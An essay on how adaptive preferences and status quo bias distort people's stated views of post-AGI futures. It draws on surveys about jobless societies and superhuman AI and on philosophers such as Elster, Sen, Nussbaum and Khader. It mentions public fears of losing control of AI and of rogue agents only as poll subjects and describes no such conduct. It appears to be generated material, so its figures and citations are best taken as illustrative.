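# Adaptive Preferences and Status Quo Bias in Judgments About AI Futures

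## How present conditions shape what people want from an AI future

Pollsters have begun to ask people what kind of life they would want if artificial intelligence took over most human work. Put simply, the question is whether they would want to live in a world where AI provides everything and nobody needs a job. Everyone who answers lives in a world of scarcity, paid work, short lives and human rule, but is asked about a world that lacks some or all of these. Philosophers and psychologists have described two effects, either of which can make an answer a poor guide to which future would be better for the person giving it. An adaptive preference is one that has adjusted to what a person could get. Status quo bias is an unjustified preference for an option because it is the present state of affairs.

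Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and "post-AGI" means the time after such systems are widely used. An AI future is a lasting arrangement of human life after AGI, covering who makes decisions, who works, how long people live and how they live. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, as distinct from what they choose when the option is real.

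Nearly all the evidence about which AI futures people want comes from stated preferences. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that people's behaviour reliably reveals their preferences only about choices they face in real life. Nobody has yet had to choose between a post-AGI society and some other kind. The closest substitute is evidence from people who already live without a job. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) reviews studies of such groups, including the unemployed and people who suddenly become wealthy, for lessons about a world with advanced AI. But even people who never need to work again live in a society that depends on other people's work.

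### Answers from a world of paid work

In surveys so far, many people reject a world without jobs. Two nonprofits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Windfall Trust, asked 1,041 people in 64 countries to suppose that AI handles most tasks and to choose between two societies. One guaranteed everyone a job with shorter hours and better conditions, and the other guaranteed everyone an income and was no longer centred on work. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, 52% chose the society with guaranteed jobs and 39% chose the one with guaranteed incomes. In the United States, the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 people to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Younger people and non-voters were the most likely to welcome the freedom to pursue their own interests, but fewer than 30% of either group did, according to Ramamurti's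 *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*.

People's answers about a future of abundance depend heavily on how the question is worded. The blogger nablatheta, in *My hobby*, paid a polling company to ask Americans whether the world would be better if everyone could work on whatever they liked, for as long as they liked, and live well while robots did the rest. 51% were in favour and 25% against. In a second version, the goods came from magic, at nobody's expense, and support fell to 38%, with 34% opposed. A third version instead gave everyone ten times their present income after inflation, which 39% favoured and 19% opposed. These were informal polls, and nablatheta does not name the company. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited its respondents online, two-thirds of them were under 35, and it does not claim that they represent any country. So none of these figures is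 the public's settled view, but they make it hard to believe that most people simply want to stop working.

Such answers may come from the world people live in now, where a job supplies an income and, for many people, company, standing and a shape to the day. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026) reports that 70% of American workers call paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose, and 64% say the same about their personal identity. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at Cambridge, told the journalist Perrigo (2026), in *People Want Jobs, Not UBI*, that the result of the jobs-or-income survey reflects how central work has been in organising societies and how people find meaning and connection through paid employment.

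A respondent who rejects a jobless world may believe that work is good in itself, or she may be picturing her current life with only the job removed, so that her friends are still at work all day and she has no other way to earn respect. The world in the question might or might not provide company and respect in other ways, and a pollster cannot tell from her answer which world she had in mind. Figures from the Collective Intelligence Project suggest that the distinction is real, since 66.8% of respondents said their job makes a meaningful contribution to the world, but only 26.6% said it met their own definition of a good job. The Project concludes that people are defending what jobs at their best are supposed to provide. I think the figures fit that reading, though they do not prove it.

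Comparing respondents in different circumstances shows only a little about how those circumstances shape their preferences. Some answers vary with wealth. People in richer regions preferred less work to more money, while respondents in South Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa leaned towards higher earnings. The preference for guaranteed jobs, however, held across income levels and in nearly every region, with North America close to an even split. Present conditions could still shape this preference. The most important one here is that most people must work for a living, and since this is true everywhere the respondents live, comparing them cannot show its effect.

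### The fox and the grapes

Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes is the standard illustration of a want shaped by circumstances. A hungry fox cannot reach some ripe grapes and declares that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1983) used the fable to introduce what he named adaptive preferences. He was criticizing the form of utilitarianism that judges a social arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants. If someone kept the fox away from the grapes, a utilitarian of this kind would conclude that the fox lost nothing, since he thought them sour anyway. But Elster argues in the title chapter that the fox thought them sour because he was convinced he would never get them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

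Taken literally, the fable is about a false belief, because the fox thinks ripe grapes are sour. Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, notes that the fox might instead have stopped wanting grapes. He would then have an adaptive preference in the strict sense, and he would be making no mistake and have everything he wanted. Holton contrasts the fox with a Stoic or a Buddhist who sets out to want only what the world offers, which may be a rational way to plan one's character. The fox's desires adjust to what he can have without his planning it, through a drive that Elster describes as working "behind his back".

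Elster bases two objections to the want-satisfaction theory on this. First, if people's wants adapted without limit, every policy would satisfy them, so the theory could not be used to choose between policies. Second, the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them.

In the fable, the grapes stay out of the fox's reach, but AI may make available some things that few people could ever have, such as a good living without a job. Someone who spent forty years learning to do without leisure, and to think poorly of people who had it, may keep refusing it even when they could have it.

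### Three kinds of conditioning

A conditioned preference is any preference that present circumstances have shaped, whether or not it is mistaken. Sour grapes is only one kind.

People may lower their aims to what they can attain. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes the economist Amartya Sen on the ill-fed and unsheltered person who still scores high on happiness after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies". She also reports Tania Burchardt's analysis of a long-running study of British people born in 1970, which found that people's aspirations depended on their social and economic background. Among sixteen-year-olds able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. In the same way, a home carer who has never had more than two weeks off in a year might say she hopes AI will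 bring her a third.

People may also favour an arrangement because it already exists. Suppose a member of a citizens' panel hears that AI-driven medicine could extend healthy life to 150 years, and she replies that eighty or so is the right length for a human life. If her only reason is that people are used to eighty, her answer shows status quo bias. Real cases are harder to interpret. The 19% who opposed a tenfold rise in everyone's income may have been showing the same bias, but one reader of *My hobby* on the forum LessWrong suggested another explanation, that people dislike offers that sound too good to be true and distrust whoever makes them.

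People can also misjudge how they would live with a change. Psychologists call predicting how one will feel under future conditions affective forecasting. Such a forecast can go wrong if it leaves out habituation, the fading of a feeling about a condition as one lives with it. A man who dreads retirement may be imagining his first empty Monday but not the routine he will later settle into. Many objections to a jobless world are forecasts of this sort, about oneself or others. One respondent in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey wrote that a guaranteed income could bring dullness, violence from boredom and a loss of meaning. Agreement was 74% among participants in Western Asia and 10% among Buddhist participants. If the remark is about people in general, one of these groups is badly wrong, but each may be right about the society it knows.

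A person's answer about an AI future can reflect lowered aims, a preference for the present and a forecast all at once. Separating them helps because different evidence bears on each. Lowered aims may rise when people see what else is possible. A person who favours the present can try to give reasons for it. Checking a forecast requires facts about people who have lived through something similar.

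### Asking too little, refusing too much, and saying yes

Conditioning can make people too hostile to AI futures, but it can also make them ask too little of a future they accept, so correcting for it takes more than raising the estimate of support. Gabriel cites Sen's observation that people with a life of misfortune and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than people from fortunate backgrounds. They may want less because they wrongly believe they are not entitled to hope for more. Gabriel worries that an AI system that simply served people's preferences would then act on compromised data and carry existing discrimination forward.

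When the Collective Intelligence Project asked respondents to pick their top three priorities for the future, they most often named healthcare (43%), food and water (38%) and meaningful work (35%). That ranking makes sense for someone without clean water, but a person might also choose these priorities because she has never thought of anything more ambitious as available to people like her.

Present conditions can also lead people to welcome a change. Financially precarious respondents in the same survey still preferred guaranteed jobs, except for those who also disliked their current job, who split roughly evenly. A worker who welcomes a jobless world because she hates her manager is judging all work by one bad job. Unfamiliar prospects don't always put people off, either. When nablatheta asked Americans whether they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth, with the option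 of changing their minds, 66% said yes and only 14% said no. Some of those who were wary mentioned overpopulation and inequality, so nablatheta asked again with both problems solved, and the answers barely changed. Perhaps these worries were never the real reasons. But a LessWrong reader remarked that overpopulation has little bearing on the respondent's own choice, which is what the question was about.

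### Why an origin is not enough

The obvious reply is that every preference has a cause. This is true of the wish for a world without jobs, and of the critic's suspicion of other people's attachment to work. A woman who loves the violin because her father played it is not mistaken to love it. If having a cause were enough to discredit a preference, no preference would count, including those of people who will live in an AI future and be shaped by it.

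The reply is correct, so a critic has to show more than where a preference came from. In the fable, the problem may be that the height of the trellis determined whether the fox thought the grapes were sour, though it has no effect on how they taste. If the fox had eaten the grapes and found them sour, his opinion would also have had a cause, but nobody would object to it on that ground. Philosophers disagree about what exactly makes an adaptive preference suspect. Some look to the process that produced it, and others to whether it harms the person who has it.

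Researchers may also find conditioning where there is none. Robeyns cites three warnings from the philosopher Serene Khader, who studied adaptive preferences among women living in deprivation. An observer may mistake an outside constraint for a feature of someone's mind, overlook that the person is trading one good against another, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. The first mistake is a real risk in interpreting AI surveys. In the Collective Intelligence Project's sample, 56% distrusted their government to do what is right, and 27% trusted it to any degree. Someone who prefers a guaranteed job to a guaranteed income may simply doubt that the payments would continue. That is a judgment about her government, quite possibly a good one, and it would be wrong to attribute it to a lack of imagination. Robeyns also cites David Clark's review of evidence from development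 studies, which found only limited support for the claim that poor people adapt their preferences to their circumstances.

Someone deciding how much an answer about an AI future should count, or judging another person's decision about it, can take three steps before settling on a weight. The first is to find out what the answer expresses, since a "no" to a jobless world may be a fear of the upheaval on the way there. The second is to test the preference against accounts of what makes an adaptive preference suspect, and with a reversal test, which asks a person who rejects a change what they think of the opposite change. The third is to compare the answer with the judgments people make once they have lived with similar changes, and with a standard that does not rest on preference, such as what people would be really free to do and be.

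## Separating a judgment of the future from fear of getting there

A voter who opposes superhuman AI may dislike the society it would lead to. Or she may like that society but expect people to lose control of the AI long before anyone lives in it. A pollster records the same "no" in both cases, so anyone who suspects bias in her answer must first find out her reason for it.

A person's answer to a question about advanced AI can combine four things. A forecast is a belief about what will probably happen. An attitude to risk is how large a chance of disaster the person would accept for a given benefit. Distrust is doubt about the people in charge, such as company executives or ministers. A judgment of the end state is a view of whether the resulting society would be good to live in if it existed and worked as described.

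Suppose Ana and Ben both think superhuman AI has a 50% chance of turning out well. Ana scores today's world at 50 out of 100, a disaster at 0 and the good outcome at 90. Going ahead has an expected score of 45, so she opposes building it. Ben opposes it too, but he scores even the good outcome at only 40, below today's world. If both came to believe that the chance of a good outcome was 60%, Ana's expected score would rise to 54 and she would support going ahead, unless she found a 40% chance of disaster unacceptable however good the alternative. Ben would remain opposed even if success were certain. Distrust usually leads people to oppose AI by lowering their estimate of the chance of a good outcome, but it can also be an objection in its own right, since a person may think that no company should make such a choice for everyone, however well it turned out.

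The tests in the following sections apply only to the judgment of the end state, because adaptive preference and status quo bias are faults in what people want. Ana's forecast is a belief about AI, so it should be checked against evidence about AI. Telling her that she is merely attached to the present gives her no reason to think AI is safe. Whether her distrust is justified depends on the record of the people she distrusts. Her caution limits how much she would risk, but it does not determine which future she would like to reach.

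### What pollsters have asked about advanced AI

*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a much-cited kind of result. It was published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works to steer technology away from large-scale risks. In autumn 2025, FLI's pollsters gave 2,000 US adults a description of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Of these adults, 64% said either that nobody should develop it until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

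These are very different answers. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm's full report, 30% said "never", while the other 34% made their answer conditional on safety. That conditional answer combines a forecast with an attitude to risk, and it doesn't show whether they would want to live with superhuman AI that was safe. Even the 30% are hard to interpret, since some of them may have said "never" because they believed nobody would ever make such a system safe.

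The same people also rated reasons for and against developing superhuman AI, and these ratings are more informative about how they judge the end state. Of the respondents, 66% called "creating abundance and eliminating scarcity" a good reason to develop it. Since 64% opposed development under present conditions, at least 30% of the sample must have seen abundance as a good reason and still opposed going ahead. Among the reasons against, loss of control and human extinction each got 66%. "Transformation of human society and values", the item closest to an objection to the end state, got 61%, the lowest of the six, though not by much.

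Bryson Gillette also scored respondents on how well they knew what current AI can do. High scorers were more likely than low scorers both to count abundance as a good reason (71% against 54%) and to oppose development for now (72% against 49%). So the people who knew most found the future more attractive but were more afraid of getting there. But low scorers endorsed fewer reasons of nearly every kind, so part of the difference may come from people with no firm view.

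In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, asked 1,007 likely voters whether they agreed with several statements (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Of these voters, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them", and 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Someone who longs for a world run by wise machines could agree with both statements, and so could someone who finds that world repellent. The pollsters also gave no counterargument to either statement, and it is easy to agree with a statement that sounds prudent.

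Voters' choices between policies depended heavily on the alternative. A ban on building more powerful systems "for the time being" beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but only 21% chose the ban when the other option was mandatory safeguards. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a similar pattern for local data centres, with 57% supporting a ban when the alternative was centres with no AI-specific rules and 38% when it was centres with safeguards. If dislike of an AI future had been the main motive, safeguards should have made less difference. The institute interprets support for the temporary ban as mostly a refusal to leave AI unregulated.

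The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asks Americans what impact they think AI will have on the country over the next ten years. Its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that in February and March, 17% expected a positive impact and 42% a negative one. By June and July the negative share was 39%, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a change too small to distinguish from chance. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. Opposition to data centres can evidently grow while people's forecast for the country stays about the same.

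Some survey questions are so broad that we can't tell which of the four ingredients produced an answer. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked for years whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI, and any of the four could make a person concerned. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, up from 37% in 2021. Nearly all of that rise had happened by the summer of 2023.

Questions about handing decisions to AI seem closer to the end state, because who decides is part of any AI future. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 US adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. But they were judging the AI they know, as companies and agencies run it now. Someone who would not let today's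 software refuse them a loan might accept a refusal from a system that had made fair decisions for fifty years.

A much larger share was ready to give AI power when the question was different. Rasmussen Reports' *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they'd give AI government power* (2025) found that 41% of likely voters aged 18 to 39 supported taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI system control most public policy, while 49% were opposed. The pollsters worked with the Heartland Institute, an advocacy group, and asked about a real change in who rules, which few others have done. Even so, a young voter might back the proposal out of contempt for the present legislature, since distrust of those in charge can make people favour an AI future as well as oppose one.

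### Polls since the incidents of summer 2026

AI security incidents in the summer of 2026 led to public warnings about rogue AI agents, and several pollsters questioned Americans again in September and October, often about danger. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The wording probably explains much of the difference, since people can worry about a risk they think is small.

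It is unclear whether the incidents changed forecasts much. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Before the incidents, 27% of the 3,008 voters in a poll described by Jain (2026) in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* already thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, so even a grim forecast does not show how much people care about AI.

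Other answers reflect distrust. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and more respondents worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults in mid-September, also reports that people tend to doubt that AI companies will manage the technology responsibly by themselves. In late September, Bryson Gillette, which ran the FLI poll, surveyed 1,000 registered voters. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of them opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over it. Opponents may have been objecting to the AI, to the companies or to the loss of control they expected.

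Many people also want AI to develop more slowly, and they can want this whatever they think of the future it leads to. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI was developing "too fast" and 8% "too slow". CBS News found that very few wanted to stop it completely, partly because people expected medical and scientific breakthroughs.

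Two poll results come closer to measuring opinions of the end state, but neither isolates them. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Some of them presumably want control as a safety measure, while others may think humans should rule themselves even if AI could do it better. To tell these groups apart, a pollster would have to ask whether they would still want human control if AI governed safely and well. Common Dreams reports that in a Data for Progress poll, 68% of likely voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently. Someone who wants a permanent ban may be rejecting the end state, but these voters had to accept or refuse the ban and the pause together.

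### Surveys about the end state

A few people have directly asked others what future they want. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports 14,866 responses to an online questionnaire that the physicist Max Tegmark put up for readers of his book *Life 3.0*. The questions included whether people wanted superintelligence at all, what a future civilisation should strive for, which of twelve scenarios for the coming millennia they preferred, and "If superintelligence arrives, who should be in control?" Respondents could answer the last question without predicting whether superintelligence will arrive, but they could still choose humans simply because they expected the machines to be dangerous. The respondents were self-selected, and many presumably came because they were already interested in AI, so their preferences are no guide to what the public wants.

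In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, the writer Holden Karnofsky describes collecting descriptions of utopias, writing some of his own, and having several hundred people recruited online rate them on a five-point scale. None averaged as high as 4. The highest-rated was a society built around freedom, in which people may do anything that does not interfere with someone else's life and technology has made everything affordable. This surprised him because his respondents leaned heavily left. A utopia centred on government scored very badly.

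He thinks the trouble is with descriptions of utopia, which tend to sound "dull, homogeneous and alien". They sound dull because they lack conflict and challenge, which give people satisfaction and often hold friendships together. They sound homogeneous because any detailed picture shows particular ways of living, which suit only some people and seem forced on the rest. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they cannot easily name, so an invented world always seems to lack something. A description that promises only freedom of choice avoids some of these problems, but is hard to picture and so not very compelling.

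Single features scored far higher than whole societies in the same survey. Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia* reports that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and the absence of racial and gender discrimination all scored 4.5 or more. That fits his explanation, but a simpler one is that a full description contains more claims, and a reader who dislikes any one of them may rate the whole lower.

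The three complaints may be about the imagined world rather than the writing. Someone who finds a world without struggle dull to read about may be right that it would be dull to live in. Status quo bias seems most likely to affect the complaint that a world is alien, and Karnofsky suspects that even today's world would sound like a dystopia to most people of a thousand years ago. Yet he also considers it reasonable to resist a very different world that one has not reached step by step. He suggests laying out a range of futures, from one like today's but without cancer to one of constant pleasure. In one future between these, people still have careers, competition and jealousy, but no one has to work for food or medical care. A pollster could use such a range to find out how much change a person welcomes and which change they refuse first.

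People also hold different kinds of ideals. Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2022), in *Profiles of an Ideal Society*, studied samples from Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found that a majority converged on four utopias, which they call Modern Green, Primitivist, Futurist and Religious, though how common each was varied by country. The study was not about AI, but it suggests a problem with offering the public a single AI future. A respondent with a religious ideal might reject a city full of robots but welcome a society where machines did the farm work and left more time for worship.

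Newer evidence adds little, mainly the Rasmussen question about lawmakers and the polls on jobs and abundance described in the previous section. So the evidence on end states consists of a self-selected web survey, an informal rating exercise, a study that was not about AI, and a few poll questions, some from advocacy groups or a blogger. None of these pollsters asked a representative national sample to judge a described AI society while taking its safety, fairness and ownership as settled. Claims about what the public thinks of life after AGI therefore rely mostly on answers about the transition to it.

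### A question about the end state alone

A pollster who wants the judgment of the end state has to fix the other ingredients in the question. For a society without paid work, the wording could be:

> Imagine a country fifty years from now. AI systems do nearly all of today's paid work. They have run for decades without seriously harming anyone, and independent inspectors are certain that this will continue. Every adult owns an equal share of them that pays enough to live well and that nobody can buy or take away. Leave aside how the country got there. Would you rather live in that country, or in your own country as it is today?

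The question includes a safety record to remove the forecast of disaster and any reason for caution. It includes equal shares to settle ownership and fairness, so that nobody has to trust an AI company's owners for their income. It leaves out who governs and how long people live. A pollster should add those changes one at a time, because if a respondent objects to several at once, the pollster can't tell which one she minds. In a question about government by AI, the safety sentence must also not promise human control. FLI's condition that superhuman AI be safe and controllable would settle who rules as well as whether anyone gets hurt.

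Respondents can still refuse to believe the assumptions. Suppose 1,000 people answer, 600 accept the description, and 420 of those (70%) choose the imagined country. The other 400 assume that somebody will seize the shares or that the machines will turn dangerous, and only 80 of them choose it. The published result would be an even split, although the people who accepted the description favoured the imagined country by more than two to one.

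Real doubters may be just as numerous, given how few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies. Karnofsky's raters gave their highest average score to a society where, by stipulation, everyone feels happy, wealthy and fulfilled. That average was still below 4, so some raters must have disbelieved the stipulation or cared about something else. Disbelief could also explain why declaring overpopulation and inequality solved made so little difference in nablatheta's poll on living forever.

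Excluding the doubters would not fix the result, because they may also want different things from the believers. A man who distrusts every institution may prize earning his own living, and he might dislike the imagined country even if he believed every word about it. It is better to ask everyone afterwards which sentences they found hard to believe, report believers and doubters separately, and then question the doubters further. Randomly varying the wording between people can also help. If a woman says that the government would soon stop the payments, the pollster can ask what she would choose if she had already received them for twenty years. If she then chooses the imagined country, her first answer expressed distrust. If she still prefers her own country and has no other doubts about the description, her answer is probably a judgment of the imagined country itself.

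## Deciding whether a preference is adaptive

Suppose a pollster tells a respondent that she would stay healthy, that her family and friends could live as long, and that she could stop whenever she liked. She believes all of this and still says, "I would not want to live for several centuries." She seems to be judging the longer life itself, but no human being has lived much past 120, and she may have stopped wanting a longer life because nobody could have one.

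Whether that would make her answer suspect depends on the account one uses. Elster and Ben Colburn look at how a preference came about. Sen, Martha Nussbaum and Khader look at how the person's life is going, whatever she thinks of it. Others defend many adaptive preferences or doubt that the label is useful. A pollster needs different evidence for each account, and the same answer can be suspect on one account but not on another.

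### Preferences that change unnoticed

By Elster's test, a preference is adaptive if the lack of an option changed what a person wants without her intending or noticing it, as happened to the fox. Deliberate character planning, like the Stoic's, does not count. Lemay (2020), in *Erreur de diagnostic*, gives the more ordinary example of a traveller who has just missed a connection and persuades himself that four more hours at the station will be a chance to relax, and that missing it was perhaps for the best.

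Two people could both say they don't want to live for centuries but have come to that preference differently. Ruth was terrified of dying as a girl. The fear faded as she grew up, and she came to find the idea of a very long life tedious, without ever connecting the two. Tom had the same fear, noticed it, and spent years reading the Stoics and training himself to be content with an ordinary lifespan. Neither would have come to prefer an ordinary lifespan if people could already live for centuries. On Elster's account, Ruth's preference is adaptive but Tom's is not, because he shaped his deliberately.

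Pollsters would have difficulty telling which of them they are talking to. Ruth can't report a process she never noticed. If someone asks why she wouldn't want to live for centuries, she will sincerely mention boredom. The pollster would need to know what Ruth would want if long lives had always been possible, and no interview can establish that.

Colburn's *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) accepts Elster's view that such a process undermines a person's autonomy, and tries to explain why. Colburn argues that the influence is covert, since it works only if the person is unaware of it, and that the person therefore hasn't decided on the resulting preference for himself. The fox, for example, can't think "I call these grapes sour only because I can't reach them" and go on thinking them sour.

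This is narrower than saying that the person doesn't know the cause. The woman who loves the violin because her father played it may never have realised why, but she could go on loving it if she found out, so the influence was not covert in Colburn's sense. His account therefore suggests that a pollster can test a suspected explanation by putting it to the respondent. If Ruth sees that she may have been consoling herself, and her distaste for a long life disappears, that supports the suspicion. If she agrees about her childhood but still finds the prospect tedious, that counts against it. The test is imperfect, since people may defend an answer out of pride or give it up to please the interviewer.

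### Experiments on things people cannot get

Psychologists have tested whether people value things less when they seem out of reach. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, changed people's beliefs about what was likely and measured what they then thought desirable. In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, they approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall in Palo Alto and Stanford University. Each person read one of five forecasts, supposedly from a group of experts, ranging from a 51%–43% win for Al Gore to a 51%–43% win for George W. Bush. They then rated, from 1 to 9, how desirable each candidate's election would be for them.

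Republicans rated both a Bush and a Gore presidency higher when the forecast favoured that candidate. Democrats rated a Gore presidency lower when he looked likely to lose. They also rated a Bush presidency slightly higher when he looked likely to win, but that shift fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Independents and undecided voters showed neither effect, presumably because they cared less about who won.

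An election forecast also shows what other people want, so some respondents may simply have been following the majority. The second experiment avoided this problem. Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a small or very large increase or cut in tuition fees. The university's trustees would decide, so the odds did not show what other students wanted. Students rated a large increase as less undesirable when it was more likely, and a large cut as less desirable when it was less likely. The odds made no difference to ratings of small changes. Students still rated cuts above increases at all odds, so the likelihood of a change affected how strongly they felt but did not reverse their preference.

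Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent studied goals that people had failed to reach. Pedersen (2020), in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, outlines their six experiments, which had 1,304 participants in Norway and the United States. In most of them, people took a practice test and received good or bad feedback at random. Half were told they had scored in the bottom 20% and half in the top 20%, as Sjåstad explains in Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?* They all then predicted, from 0 to 10, how they would feel if they reached the top 10% on the real test.

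People who received bad feedback on a test expected to be less happy about a top score than the other participants did. They also claimed that the test had little to do with who they were or how well they would do in life. The experimenters then gave everyone a top score, and both groups were equally happy. So the people who received bad feedback had underestimated how much they would enjoy succeeding. The election and tuition experiments could not have shown this, because no one in them later reported how the outcome felt.

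The two sets of results seem to conflict over who is affected. Kay and colleagues found the effect only where people had a lot at stake, whereas in Sjåstad's experiments the main exception was the people most motivated to achieve, who kept predicting, correctly, that a top score would make them happy. The results may differ because a student can't change a decision by the trustees but can still try harder on a test. If so, adaptation should be strongest when people care about something and think they can do nothing to get it, which is the position of most people who have been afraid of dying.

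These experiments make it plausible that Ruth's preference is adaptive in Elster's sense, but don't establish it. A lifelong certainty about death might have a much larger effect than a forecast that someone reads in a minute. Even a large average effect would not show that Ruth was one of the people affected. Nothing in the results suggests that people who never cared about living longer have talked themselves out of wanting to.

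Another question is whether adapting was a mistake. *Why do we give up so easily?* (Folkestad 2017) reports Sjåstad's view that playing down a goal can be useful because it frees a person to pursue something else, but only if the goal really is out of reach. By that standard, it was sensible for Ruth's grandmother to decide that eighty years were enough. The same attitude would harm Ruth if a treatment arrived and she turned it down.

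### Preferences that hide a deprivation

Sen's example of an ill-fed person who scores high on happiness raises the question of what we can infer when a deprived person says she is satisfied. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) argues that it makes sense for deprived people to limit their desires to what seems feasible, because this spares them disappointment. They are still deprived even if they are satisfied, which Sen considers a problem for any measure based on happiness or satisfied desire.

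Sen's best-known example comes from a health survey at Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine (Lal and Seal, *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*, 1949). He discusses its figures for widows and widowers in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). Among the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of the widows. The word "indifferent" leaves more to personal judgment than "ill" does, and 45.6% of widowers but no widows used it to describe their health. Widows in rural Bengal were among the worst-off people in the country, so Sen did not believe they were so much healthier than the men. He thought they had learned to expect very little.

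The contrast could also mean that widowers complained more than their health justified. Ruling this out requires evidence other than self-reports, and Sen uses such evidence elsewhere. He calculates that India would have had about 30 million more women in the 1980s if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's. Women can't have been getting a fair share of food and medical care if so many were missing, however few complained. Some of his examples are disputed, though. Lemay notes that the economist Bina Agarwal challenged the case of the woman who eats less because she thinks she deserves less than her husband.

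Sen's argument implies that Ruth's contentment with eighty years of life is poor evidence that eighty years are enough, but not that her preference is wrong. To show that it is wrong, someone would have to argue that a life of eighty years is a deprivation, and Ruth's state of mind is not evidence either way.

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, holds that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. She judges preferences against a list of central human capabilities, the things every person should be able to do or be. She admits that the list includes many things that women over the ages have not wanted for themselves. Her example is a group of women she met in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to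 question it. Afterwards they petitioned the local government for water, electricity and a health visitor.

Nussbaum does not object to adaptation as such. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, recalls her example of a child who wants to fly like a bird and gives up the wish. It is good that the child adapts to this limit, since he would otherwise be frustrated for life. He differs from the women without clean water because people have a right to expect clean water but not the ability to fly. One can therefore apply Nussbaum's criterion without knowing how a preference came about, by comparing the preference with a defensible list of what people have a right to expect.

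Terlazzo objects that Nussbaum never states exactly when a preference counts as adaptive. She also argues that any definition based on a list of goods disrespects people whose idea of a good life differs from the list. Even if nobody forces them to live differently, the state has declared in advance that their preferences are defective. Nussbaum replies that the list only guarantees opportunities, so a person who turns one down is exercising a choice that the list protects.

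Khader's definition in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) combines a standard of this kind with a prediction. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she counts a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it under conditions that do not favour flourishing, and we believe the person might be persuaded to change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions. Khader avoids saying that the bad conditions caused the preference, because she does not want to portray people as mere victims of circumstance. She also denies that such preferences must be irrational or unconscious. She deliberately leaves her idea of flourishing vague so that outsiders and the people concerned can work out its details together.

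In line with her warning about overlooked trade-offs, Khader does not count people as having adaptive preferences when they are making the best of a bad choice. A woman might have unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV, because refusing would anger him and could threaten her income and safety. Khader does not infer that the woman places little value on her health. The reviewer finds the example odd, since the woman may simply be avoiding the more immediate danger. Khader also allows that a person can act rationally on an adaptive preference, in which case she recommends changing the conditions and leaving the preference alone. More generally, the reviewer asks why a preference should be called adaptive, rather than a choice made in bad conditions, if nothing is wrong with it.

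### Defenders of adaptive preferences

Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing. He lets the person who has the preference judge it. If she reflects on it and endorses it, having formed it in response to her options does not discredit it. For example, someone who takes up hill walking after moving to a town without a theatre can understand why she did so and be glad of it.

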